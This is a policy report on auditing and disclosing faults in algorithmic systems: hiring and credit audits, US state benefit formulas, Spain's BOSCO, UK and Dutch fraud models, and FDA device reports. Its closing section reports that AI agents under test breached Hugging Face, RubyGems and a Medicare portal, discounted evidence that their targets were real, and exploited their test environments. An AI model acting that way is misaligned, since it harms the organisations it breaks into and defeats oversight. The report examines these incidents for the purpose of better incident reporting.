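### An employment agency's five years of decisions

A public body can also open its records to an outside auditor, as Barcelona's employment agency, Barcelona Activa, did. The agency's staff turn an employer's vacancy into search terms, enter them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, and choose a shortlist from the profiles it returns. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

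Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gaps appeared when the auditor divided the shortlisting results by type of job.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
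| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Women did as well as men in part-time and low-paid jobs but worse in full-time and better-paid ones. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. People aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

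Galdón-Clavell argues that this system would have passed an audit like New York's. That is plausible for the overall comparison of men and women, but New York also requires comparisons by race, and the Barcelona data did not record race.

The audit could not establish what caused the gaps. The platform might have ranked women lower, the staff might have passed over them, or the candidates might have had different experience. The dataset had no information on qualifications or work history, and 24% of the records lacked gender. TalentClue's maker did not disclose its matching method to the agency or the auditor. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did. The agency also kept no record of the search terms or the reasons for choosing one candidate over another.

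The auditor could find the gaps from ordinary operating records, but she would have needed a log of searches and filters to trace their cause. She could then have rerun the searches and checked whether women disappeared before or after staff saw the profiles. Without the log, the agency doesn't know whether to retrain its staff or complain to its supplier. The paper recommends keeping these records but does not report any repair.

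The results also depended on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would still have been about 3.3 points, so the relative difference narrowed as well. A single inspection in 2017 would have found a gap that later shrank, and one in 2022 would have missed most of the problem.

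### What a regulator should ask to see

No supervisor can fully inspect every model. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) use an economic model to study what a regulator should ask for when it can see only a short description of a lender's model.

The lender chooses a function f that turns an applicant's data x into a score, and it chooses the one that serves its own interests. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between groups. It sees only an approximation of the scores based on a few variables:

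f(x) ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The numbers b₁ to bₖ show how strongly the scores move with each of the k variables. The regulator can forbid models for which these numbers look wrong. Its main decision is which variables to include in the description, and it has three options:

1. Allow only models so simple that the description is complete.
2. Allow complex models and ask for a general explanation, built from the variables that best summarise the scores.
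3. Allow complex models and ask for a targeted explanation, built from the variables most closely related to the problem the regulator fears.

Suppose income and past defaults account for most of a score, and the applicant's phone type accounts for very little. A general explanation would leave out phone type. But if phone type differs greatly between groups and produces much of the gap in approvals, a targeted explanation would include it.

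The researchers tested the options on US credit bureau data. They trained a complex scoring model on more than 200,000 borrowers, using over 500 variables, and measured the results on other borrowers. The gap is the difference in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants.

| Policy | Approval gap |
|---|---|
| No regulation | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple model only | About 3.5 points |
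| Complex model, general explanation | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, targeted explanation | Close to zero |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting defaults. In a second test, the regulator wanted scores that would hold up in a bad economy, a concern similar to the ECB's. Complex models under suitable rules again did better than simple ones.

A simple model can still be the right choice, but in the researchers' theory only when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe simply than the difference between that model and the one the lender would choose. If the two sides disagree about one or two variables, the regulator can monitor just those. But if the lender's interests distort the model in many complicated ways, a short description will miss most of the distortions, and requiring a model anyone can read may be safer.

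One weakness of a targeted explanation is that the regulator must know what to look for. A description designed to reveal gaps between racial groups could easily miss the program that misreads weekly wages. Blattner and colleagues also assume that the regulator cannot see the whole model, so their results do not show when the benefits of full access outweigh its drawbacks. They built the scoring model themselves, so they did not find a defect in one that a lender was using.

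Their results and the evidence from real inspections suggest asking many firms for targeted results and only some for full access. A supervisor could require every large lender to report approval rates by group at the cutoff it uses, then demand the data and the model where the gap between groups is wide or the lender is especially important. It should also inspect a few lenders at random, because targeted questions reveal only the faults someone thought to ask about.

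### Costly, confidential and few

The ECB's review took more than four years and relied heavily on outside consultants. Because consultancies also work for banks, their contracts had to keep the teams separate and bar them from related work immediately afterwards. Even before the review, European supervisors had too few people to handle banks' requests to approve new or altered models. The review added to the queue, since repairing a model can change it enough to require another inspection.

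The ECB responded by planning lighter visits and more remote reviews for less important models, so its supervisors will rely more on documents for those models. This is a reasonable compromise when a model covers a small amount of lending, provided a worrying answer can still lead to a full test. Size is a less reliable guide for models that judge people, because a tool that rejects every applicant over 55 at a small employer seriously harms each of them, however little money is involved.

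Confidentiality limits what the public can learn. A refused applicant cannot tell from the Bureau's account whether it criticised her lender, and researchers cannot check its analysis. The bank and its supervisor still know about the defect and can act on it, which matters most, but confidentiality makes redress harder for people the model has already treated wrongly. The Bureau described orders to improve future models, but none to reconsider past refusals. Supervisors could publish more without naming anyone, as the ECB did when it gave counts of findings by subject and severity for 65 banks. The Bureau did not even say how many lenders it had examined.

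The hardest objection to answer is that such inspections are few. Bank supervisors have legal powers and technical staff built up over decades, and most companies that use hiring or pricing models are never inspected by anyone comparable. The ECB also deliberately favoured large and weak-looking models, so its rates of severe findings may be higher than for the average bank model, although it considered its sample sufficiently representative of the models in use.

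Numbers also affect how firms behave. If a supervisor inspects 20 of 1,000 firms each year at random, the chance that a particular firm receives at least one visit in ten years is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

At those odds, a firm may find proxy compliance cheaper than a repair. Smaller inspections would let a supervisor reach more firms with the same staff. The inspector at the lender with the wage error needed 200 files and the matching payslips, but no access to the code.

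## Obtaining code and data through courts and information requests

People without a supervisor's powers can sometimes get similar material by suing the body that uses the model or by filing a freedom of information request. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath before trial. Most known cases concern governments, because constitutional rights and information laws bind public bodies far more than private firms. The drivers who wanted Uber to explain its decisions had to rely on data protection law instead.

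### Arkansas: from an unexplained cut to a fault in the software

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled and elderly people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state began using a formula called RUGs instead, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The formula came from interRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers. An assessor enters answers about a person's health, and the software sorts the person into a category with a set number of hours.

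About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyer who led their case. Some people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia or multiple sclerosis lost 20% to 50% of their care. The state said that many others gained hours, but recipients replied that the state had produced no data on increases or cuts.

*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. She had 56 hours of help a week, but after her 2016 assessment she was due to get 32, although her condition had not improved. The assessor could not explain why. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, recalled nurses telling people, "It's not me; it's the computer."

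In May 2016 Legal Aid sued in federal court on behalf of two recipients, Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs. The suit relied on due process, the constitutional rule that a state must give people proper notice and a fair chance to object before taking away a benefit. Justia's docket for *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* shows that in July the judge dismissed Ledgerwood's claims and ordered the state not to cut Jacobs's care before the final ruling, but declined to stop the state from using the tool on everyone else.

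The recipients' lawyers learned how the formula worked only after they sued. It used about 60 of the many answers, and for some people a score of three instead of four on one item meant dozens fewer hours a month. De Liban kept a list of absurd results. In one, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. These results made the formula look crude, but they didn't show that the software was calculating it wrongly.

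That came out at the trial in October 2016. De Liban asked Brant Fries, the president of interRAI and a developer of its algorithms, whether he could work out a person's category himself from their assessment. Fries did this for Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the state had been using the wrong calculation and would restore her hours.

The software vendor had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had harmed about 19% of all beneficiaries, though he denied that it was an error. New York used the same version, and he considered the choice between it and the other version a very close call, although his report called the other version a slightly better match for Arkansas.

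There was no such dispute about cerebral palsy, which the vendor had coded wrongly. The error produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The vendor's president called it "an error on our part". It seems to have emerged after the trial, and the recipients' lawyer credits media scrutiny with forcing the state to fix errors in the algorithm.

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on the inadequate notices but rejected her claim that the state lacked clear standards for its decisions. The state then began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. Such a list would not have helped Dobbs find the coding error, because she had cerebral palsy in both years and the list would not have shown it as a change.

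The state resumed using the formula, now with the new notices, and cut Dobbs's hours again before quietly restoring them. Jacobs had died by July 2017, when the judge awarded her lawyers their fees.

A second lawsuit stopped the formula on different grounds. State law requires agencies to announce a proposed rule and invite public comments. In May 2018 a state judge found that the department had not adequately announced the switch, and barred it from using the formula until it adopted the rule properly (Associated Press, 2018). The department reissued the formula as an emergency rule, and the judge held it in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. A new system followed in 2019, and De Liban told The Markup, in *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?*, that its eligibility test removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified.

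The courts ruled on notices and rulemaking, but the fault was discovered because a lawyer could question the one person able to redo the calculation by hand. None of the documents the state had to send Jacobs contained enough information to redo it.

### Idaho: a visible calculation built on bad data

Idaho's notices contained more information. The state sets a yearly budget for the care of each adult with a developmental disability, using a formula that adds and subtracts dollar amounts. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman whose budget notice came with a copy of her calculation. Her calculation for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75, and the software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other changes.

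Someone reading it could check the arithmetic and her age, but could not tell why her age cost her $3,190.68 or why her budget was lower than the year before. When Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state calculated such amounts, the state said the method was a trade secret.

The ACLU sued in 2012 (*K.W. v. Armstrong*). In an interview with Stanley (2017), *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, Eppink recalled that within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. The ACLU hired experts to examine the formula and the data behind it, and questioned the officials responsible. Eppink said "everybody was pointing around in a circle", with each official saying that somebody else understood the calculation.

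The state had started with 3,512 records of past spending and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest lacked essential data or had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, or 21% of the original total. The court put the unused share at 66%, which is correct only as a share of the roughly 2,200 records left after the first 1,300 were discarded. One region was also substantially underrepresented.

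The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound formula. The court answered that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. A large enough random sample would support the state's argument, but these records were those left after a series of record-keeping failures, and people with incomplete records may need different care from the rest.

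There was also direct evidence of bad results. State officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. Before the state abolished human reconsideration of the budgets, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they examined. People who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad budget, so that figure is a poor guide to the average participant, but it should have prompted the state to check how many people received too little, which it had never done.

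In March 2016 the US District Court for the District of Idaho ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process. It told the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on repairing the formula and testing it regularly. Three months later, its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the state's methods for setting budgets.

The lawsuit also delayed some of the work it was meant to bring about. A programme manager testified that the state had intended to test the formula regularly, but had received legal advice to halt testing and improvements during the case. A test that found a fault would have given the plaintiffs evidence. The dispute over access continued with the next tool Idaho considered, whose publisher did not let recipients see the manual. ACLU of Idaho (2023) reports that a judge refused to let the state withhold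 the manual from recipients throughout the process.

### Nebraska: a pending case

Nebraska introduced another interRAI tool in 2025 to set funding for people with developmental disabilities. The tool lowered funding levels for nearly 600 people, while 717 more people gained access to services after its introduction, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. The increase in access is partly due to a separate effort to clear a waiting list.

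Nicholas Bessey is one of those who lost funding. In September 2025 his mother received a notice that his level would be "Intermediate" and that it "has not changed". The notice gave no dollar amount, but his yearly budget had fallen 35%, from about $194,000 to $126,000, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), filed in March and announced in May.

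At a hearing in January 2026, Bessey's mother pointed out answers in his assessment that she said were wrong, including those about his medications, his health conditions and how much help he needs with meals. The department upheld the cut because she had not shown that correcting any of them would change his funding level. According to the petition, she could not have shown this because the department has never published how answers determine funding levels. She could see the answers but not what they were worth. Families in Idaho had that information, although they could not see where the amounts came from.

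No court has yet decided whether the tool is faulty or the notice is unlawful. Nebraska Public Media's *Developmental disability advocates seek fresh takes on policy* reports that none of 230 individual appeals had succeeded.

Information requests have not helped either. In August 2026 the department announced a $420,000 review of the assessment system by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, then said it would choose a reviewer by competitive bidding. Curt Safranek, whose son also lost funding, asked for emails that mentioned the consultancy. *Nebraska Disability Advocate Sues DHHS Over Public Records Delays* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the department quoted him $976,263.77 and delivery in September 2076. When he limited the request to nine months of emails, it quoted $474,383.02 and delivery in October 2051. Safranek sued in October 2026.

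### BOSCO: test results came years before the source code

Freedom of information law worked better in Spain, at least for part of what the applicants wanted. BOSCO is the Spanish government's software for deciding who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that campaigns for public transparency, had built an online guide to the discount and heard from people the system had refused even though they appeared to qualify.

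In 2018 Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council decided in 2019 that Civio should get the specification and test results but not the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property rights. Civio compared the documents with the legal conditions for the discount and found that the software refused some eligible people.

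Civio went to court for BOSCO's code and lost twice because judges accepted the government's arguments about intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court ruled in Civio's favour on 11 September 2025. It held that neither argument justified withholding the code in this case, and that citizens need to be able to check software used to decide whether they receive a public benefit. The court did not decide whether BOSCO had treated any particular applicant correctly.

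Civio had found the wrongful refusals six years before it won the right to the code. Code is still useful because a specification can reveal that someone translated the law into the wrong rules, but not that a programmer implemented the right rules badly, as happened with the rules for cerebral palsy in Arkansas. Finding such errors requires either the code or real cases to recalculate.

### A fairness analysis from the UK welfare department

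In Britain, information requests exposed a problem that officials had already measured. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning model to flag possible fraud among people applying for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In February 2024 the department's staff compared how the model treated different groups. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through freedom of information requests, and the *Guardian* reported on it in December 2024.

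The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model wrongly flagged people from some groups for investigation more often than others. Before releasing the document, the department removed which groups fared worse, so outsiders could not calculate an impact ratio. The department had not tested for differences by race or sex.

A few months before the release, the department had said that the system raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, because an employee makes the final decision on every claim. The employee's review may prevent a wrongful refusal, but people are still investigated and still have to wait for money they requested because they cannot manage without it.

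Department staff found the disparity in the model's results without an outside request. British equality law requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect protected groups, but it doesn't prescribe a statistical test like this one. The request let people outside the department check its reassurance against its own figures. The department decided it was reasonable to keep using the model.

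### The Dutch scandal happened under data protection law

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the strongest counterexample to the idea that data protection duties expose discrimination. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters or demanded that they repay everything because of small mistakes. Many fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

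One part of this was a risk model that scored applications for benefits, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Between 2016 and 2018, one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials also used nationality when they searched for organised fraud. Under a harsh reading of the law, which the courts long upheld, they demanded the whole sum back over a missing receipt. Removing the citizenship indicator from the model would therefore not have prevented most of the harm.

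Dutch law gave people a right to see their personal data long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, but parents did not discover the indicator that way. They didn't know that a model had selected them. An employee also handled each case afterwards, so the authority could have argued that there was no fully automated decision to explain. When parents received copies of their files in 2019, many pages were blacked out.

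Others pieced the story together from different material. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented parents from one childcare agency, collected their cases and challenged the authority in court. The National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of these families in 2017. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL then used leaked documents and sources inside the government, while members of parliament kept demanding answers.

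The Dutch data protection authority established the role of nationality in July 2020, after examining the tax authority's records and questioning it. The regulator concluded that the processing was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros. The nationality indicator had been out of the model for about three years by the time of the fine.

Data protection law contributed to that finding by giving the regulator the power to demand the records and a rule to judge them by. The duties to inform individuals contributed little. The regulator's investigation was more like a bank inspection than an access request, and it came after the press had already made the affair a national scandal.

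### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are known because somebody obtained the material and found something in it, so we can't use them to estimate how often a lawsuit or request succeeds, or how many systems are faulty. Lawyers also choose their cases. A formula that suddenly cuts someone's care in half attracts a lawsuit, but one that gives everybody 2% too little, or pays some people too much, probably doesn't.

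The individual appeals in Arkansas offer a glimpse of the failures. Of 196 people who had appealed at one point before the ruling, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds. If the diabetes omission harmed 19% of these people, as Fries estimated for beneficiaries in general, the number affected was about:

196 × 0.19 ≈ 37

The true number was probably higher, because people whose care had been cut were more likely to appeal. So dozens of people may have appealed a result that the omission had lowered, and almost none of them won. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged for everyone else.

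Much of the Arkansas and Idaho evidence also comes from the lawyers who won those cases. The central facts don't depend on their word, because the Arkansas vendor admitted the coding error and the Idaho court took its figures from the state's own analyst. Claims about how many people a system harmed, and how badly, deserve more caution.

Which cases get this far depends on money. Eppink estimated that testing Idaho's formula cost the ACLU about $50,000, and the court awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in legal fees for four years of work. In Arkansas, the federal judge awarded fees for 378.9 hours, half of what Legal Aid had asked for. Few people could pay such costs in advance, and a mistake that affects only a handful of people may never justify them.

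### How long disclosure took and what could have shortened it

| Case | Legal duty used | Material that revealed the fault | Time until it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Due process; state rulemaking law | Hand calculation by the formula's developer | About 10 months for diabetes | One plaintiff's hours restored at once; formula barred after 28 months |
| Idaho | Due process; Medicaid law | Formula, data records and sworn testimony | Under 5 years from the 2011 notices to the ruling | Order to repair and test the formula |
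| Spain | Freedom of information | Specification and test results | Less than a year after the request | Access to the code ordered in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Freedom of information | The department's own fairness analysis | About 10 months from analysis to publication | Model stayed in use |
| Netherlands | Data protection regulator's powers | The tax authority's records and answers | About 4 years after the indicator's introduction | Fine; indicator already gone |

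The length of a case is a poor measure of the harm done meanwhile. Idaho's took the longest, but an early court order restored budgets to their level before July 2011 and later covered everyone in the programme. In Arkansas the first fault emerged within a year, yet the judge had protected only Jacobs. For someone who lost 24 hours of care a week, as Dobbs stood to, each month of delay meant the loss of:

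24 × 52 / 12 = 104 hours

A better explanation could have saved most of that time in Arkansas. If the first letters in 2016 had listed the conditions that counted towards each person's hours, people with cerebral palsy or diabetes could have seen that their condition was missing. The list would have had to come from the running software, because one copied from interRAI's manual might have included cerebral palsy even though the code mishandled it, and the letter would then have hidden the fault.

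In Idaho, publishing the formula from the start would have saved only the months before the judge ordered its release. The fault was in the data, and people could have found it much sooner from a technical file that gave the number of discarded records and the reasons for discarding them. The files required by the AI Act could serve this purpose, but they go to officials, who would have to read them and act. If the Dutch tax authority had published a list of its model's inputs in 2016, it could have prompted objections, because people can question the use of citizenship without knowing statistics.

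Time would have been easiest to save in Spain and Britain, because the revealing documents already existed. If the law had required agencies to publish test results when a system goes into use and after each later test, Civio would not have needed to file its request, and British claimants would have learned about the disparities in early 2024. Such a rule would also give officials a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass them, so the law would have to require the tests too.

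## Reporting failures after deployment

Firms write technical files and bias audits on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident report starts from a harm or a near miss, so the investigator has a specific failure to explain, which ought to make defects easier to find. But someone first has to notice the failure and connect it to the model, and by then it may already have hurt people.

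### Where a report can get lost

Suppose a hospital uses a model to mark suspicious spots on lung scans, and the model misses a tumour. Before anyone repairs the model, somebody must detect the failure, judge it serious enough to report, report it, and investigate the cause.

If a model misses a tumour, another hospital may find it a year later without knowing that a model read the first scan. If the first hospital hears about it, its staff may blame the radiologist. A doctor who does suspect the model may not know where to report it. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* lists unclear reporting channels and lack of awareness among the likely reasons why healthcare providers report so little. It attributes about 0.5% of reports in the main US database to medical institutions and 0.7% to voluntary reporters.

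Most of the other reports come from manufacturers, who must judge whether their own product failed seriously enough to report. They also may not be able to find out what happened. In one report on a blood glucose monitor, the manufacturer wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot the device with its staff.

### What 943 reports reveal about AI medical devices

Medical device reports are the best available evidence on what incident reports reveal about AI, because US law has required them for decades. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched MAUDE for AI devices and linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

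Two products account for 63% of the reports. A system that identifies microbes had 319, and DarioHealth's glucose monitor had 275. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but its table contradicts this. The four largest product categories contain 776 reports, or 82%, and four devices cannot have more reports than the four largest categories.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 36 of 691 AI devices. The other devices may be safe, or hospitals may rarely use them, or nobody may have noticed their mistakes.

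The reports also leave out basic facts, more often than reports on medical devices in general do.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The paper's counts for the second row, 610 of 943, give 65% rather than 73%, but 65% is still well above the general figure. The missing location matters most for a model, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients. Without the location, an engineer can't check whether the errors all came from the same kind of hospital.

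Even complete entries can mislead people into blaming the software if they count deaths and injuries without reading the descriptions. The 943 reports include two deaths of glucose monitor users, neither attributed to the device. In another case, a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed this as an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst.

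### Whether the form can describe a model error

A manufacturer can report that a model gave one patient a wrong result. The FDA's form has categories for death, injury and malfunction, and regulators use additional codes for problems with software, output and use. None of these codes is specific to AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* had to screen reports by hand to find AI failures.

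The form has no place to report a fault that appears only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. If the estimates were right, about 20 of the 100 would be healthy, but 70 are. No single healthy patient proves the device wrong, because an 80% chance of disease still means a 20% chance of being healthy. Each doctor sees only a few of these healthy patients, whose results could be due to chance, and so has nothing to report.

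The same problem makes it hard to detect a device that works worse for women or becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change. These defects are among the most typical in predictive models, but under the FDA's system, they are not reportable events. A doctor who finds a tool useless may stop looking at it, and nobody would report that as a malfunction either. Researchers could measure the defect in Epic's first sepsis model, for example, only by combining data from thousands of hospital stays.

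Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every three months on changes to the training data or to the patients on whom hospitals use the device. They add that labels could list the groups on which the manufacturer tested the device. They cite as a precedent the federal model card requirements for health software, which are about to end.

European officials have drafted a broader definition of a serious incident for the AI Act. Under Article 73, an incident may include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy (Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*). Latham & Watkins explain that an indirect link to the harm is enough, so a model's wrong analysis would count even if a doctor made the final decision. For discrimination, though, the draft covers only large-scale violations, such as a credit score that excludes people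 who live in certain areas (A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). To know that a violation is large-scale, a firm must already have compared many decisions.

The broader definition will do little for the lung scan model, since Article 73 will barely apply to medical devices.

### How soon recalls came

A recall shows that somebody found a fault and acted on it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, counting each pairing of a device with a recall number as one recall. Of these, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared the same way. When the study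 ended, 59% of the recalls were still unresolved.

Most AI devices reach the US market through a procedure that does not require testing on new patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, which suggests that some makers could have found the faults before selling the devices. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that they sell to more hospitals, so more people use their devices and notice mistakes.

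In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted devices instead of recalls and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903, half of the 43 within 458 days of authorisation. They also searched for each device in MAUDE and in a database of the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
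|---|---|---|
| Both databases | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European safety notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices that appeared in MAUDE were much more likely to have been recalled, so the reports contain a useful signal. But the researchers could match a MAUDE report to only 14 of the 43 recalled devices. For the other 29, the maker or the FDA apparently learned of the fault some other way, unless the search by product name missed a report. The European notices are weaker evidence because manufacturers issue them to announce corrections, so they would be expected to coincide with recalls.

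Ren and colleagues did not check whether the reports came before the recalls, so we can't use their figures to answer the third question, how many recalls began with a report. The fourth question has a clearer answer because a recall is a correction, though often a slow one.

### How OpenAI missed its own warnings

In 2026 the developers of general-purpose models had to report a different kind of failure. Their AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, got into other organisations' systems. Several of these events happened during tests of models not yet on sale, so they only partly fit a definition of defects in deployed models, even though the agents entered real systems.

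The best-documented case is OpenAI's. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models in a test had reached the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents later broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI admitted in its report on the breach that "some early signals" could have led to a faster response.

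OpenAI had therefore detected the defect, but its staff misjudged how serious it was. A duty to report serious incidents does not help much with such misjudgments, because the same staff would decide whether the duty applied.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also notified the European Commission's AI Office. According to the blog thezvi, it later paused training its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold.

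### Which disclosures the law required

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. It published six of them in September, the first under a reporting framework it had designed itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

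Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

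| Event | How it came to light | Did the law require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face announced it, then OpenAI named its own agents | To the AI Office, probably yes; to the public, no |
| OpenAI agents target the software registry RubyGems (May) | Independent security researchers published it in September | Unclear; OpenAI filed no report with the AI Office |
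| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal (June) | The Australian government learned of it in September | No known duty under an AI law; data breach rules may have applied |
| Ten OpenAI cases from the September and October batches | OpenAI published them | Publication was voluntary |
| Four Anthropic incidents during tests | Anthropic published them | Publication was voluntary; a duty to tell the AI Office is in dispute |

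OpenAI's new framework was voluntary, but the company had good reason to expect that outsiders would reveal more cases if it didn't do so itself. The RubyGems researchers had published their findings on a Friday, and OpenAI announced the framework the following Wednesday, though it may have planned it long before. At the start of the month, the Commission had also warned developers to take incident reports seriously. OpenAI disputes part of the RubyGems account, saying that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

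The Medicare case is the clearest example of the harm a late report can do. For about three months, the people responsible for the portal could not check what the agent had seen or fix the weakness it had used. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports on general-purpose AI.

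### Do 19 cases mean worse models or better detection?

OpenAI published almost five times as many cases as Anthropic, but this says little about whose models are safer. The number of published cases depends on how much people use the models, how often the models fail, how many failures the company detects, and how many it publishes. Take two invented developers whose agents each carry out a million tasks:

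| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 10 | 40 |
| Share the developer detects | 90% | 10% |
| Cases it publishes | 9 | 4 |

Developer B's agents fail four times as often, yet it publishes fewer than half as many cases. A regulator that punished developers for high case counts would encourage them to monitor less. Babic and colleagues likewise note that the makers of the microbe system and the glucose monitor may be more diligent than others about reporting. But a company could also excuse any number of failures by praising its own monitoring.

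Who found the failures, and when, also helps to tell the two explanations apart. A company with good detection should find most failures quickly and before outsiders do. By that standard, OpenAI's detection was poor in the spring of 2026, because Hugging Face and the RubyGems researchers uncovered important cases and the company took months to discover others. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, so the autumn publications largely reflect a search through old records, not a new wave of failures.

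Better detection is only part of the explanation, because the models also had a real defect. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their test environment. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also paused training, which it is unlikely to have done if only its record-keeping had changed.

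To compare developers, a regulator would need the number of tasks their agents performed and a common definition of a case. MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, has lacked a comparable count for decades. It does not record how often hospitals use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

### What the AI Act and California's SB 53 require

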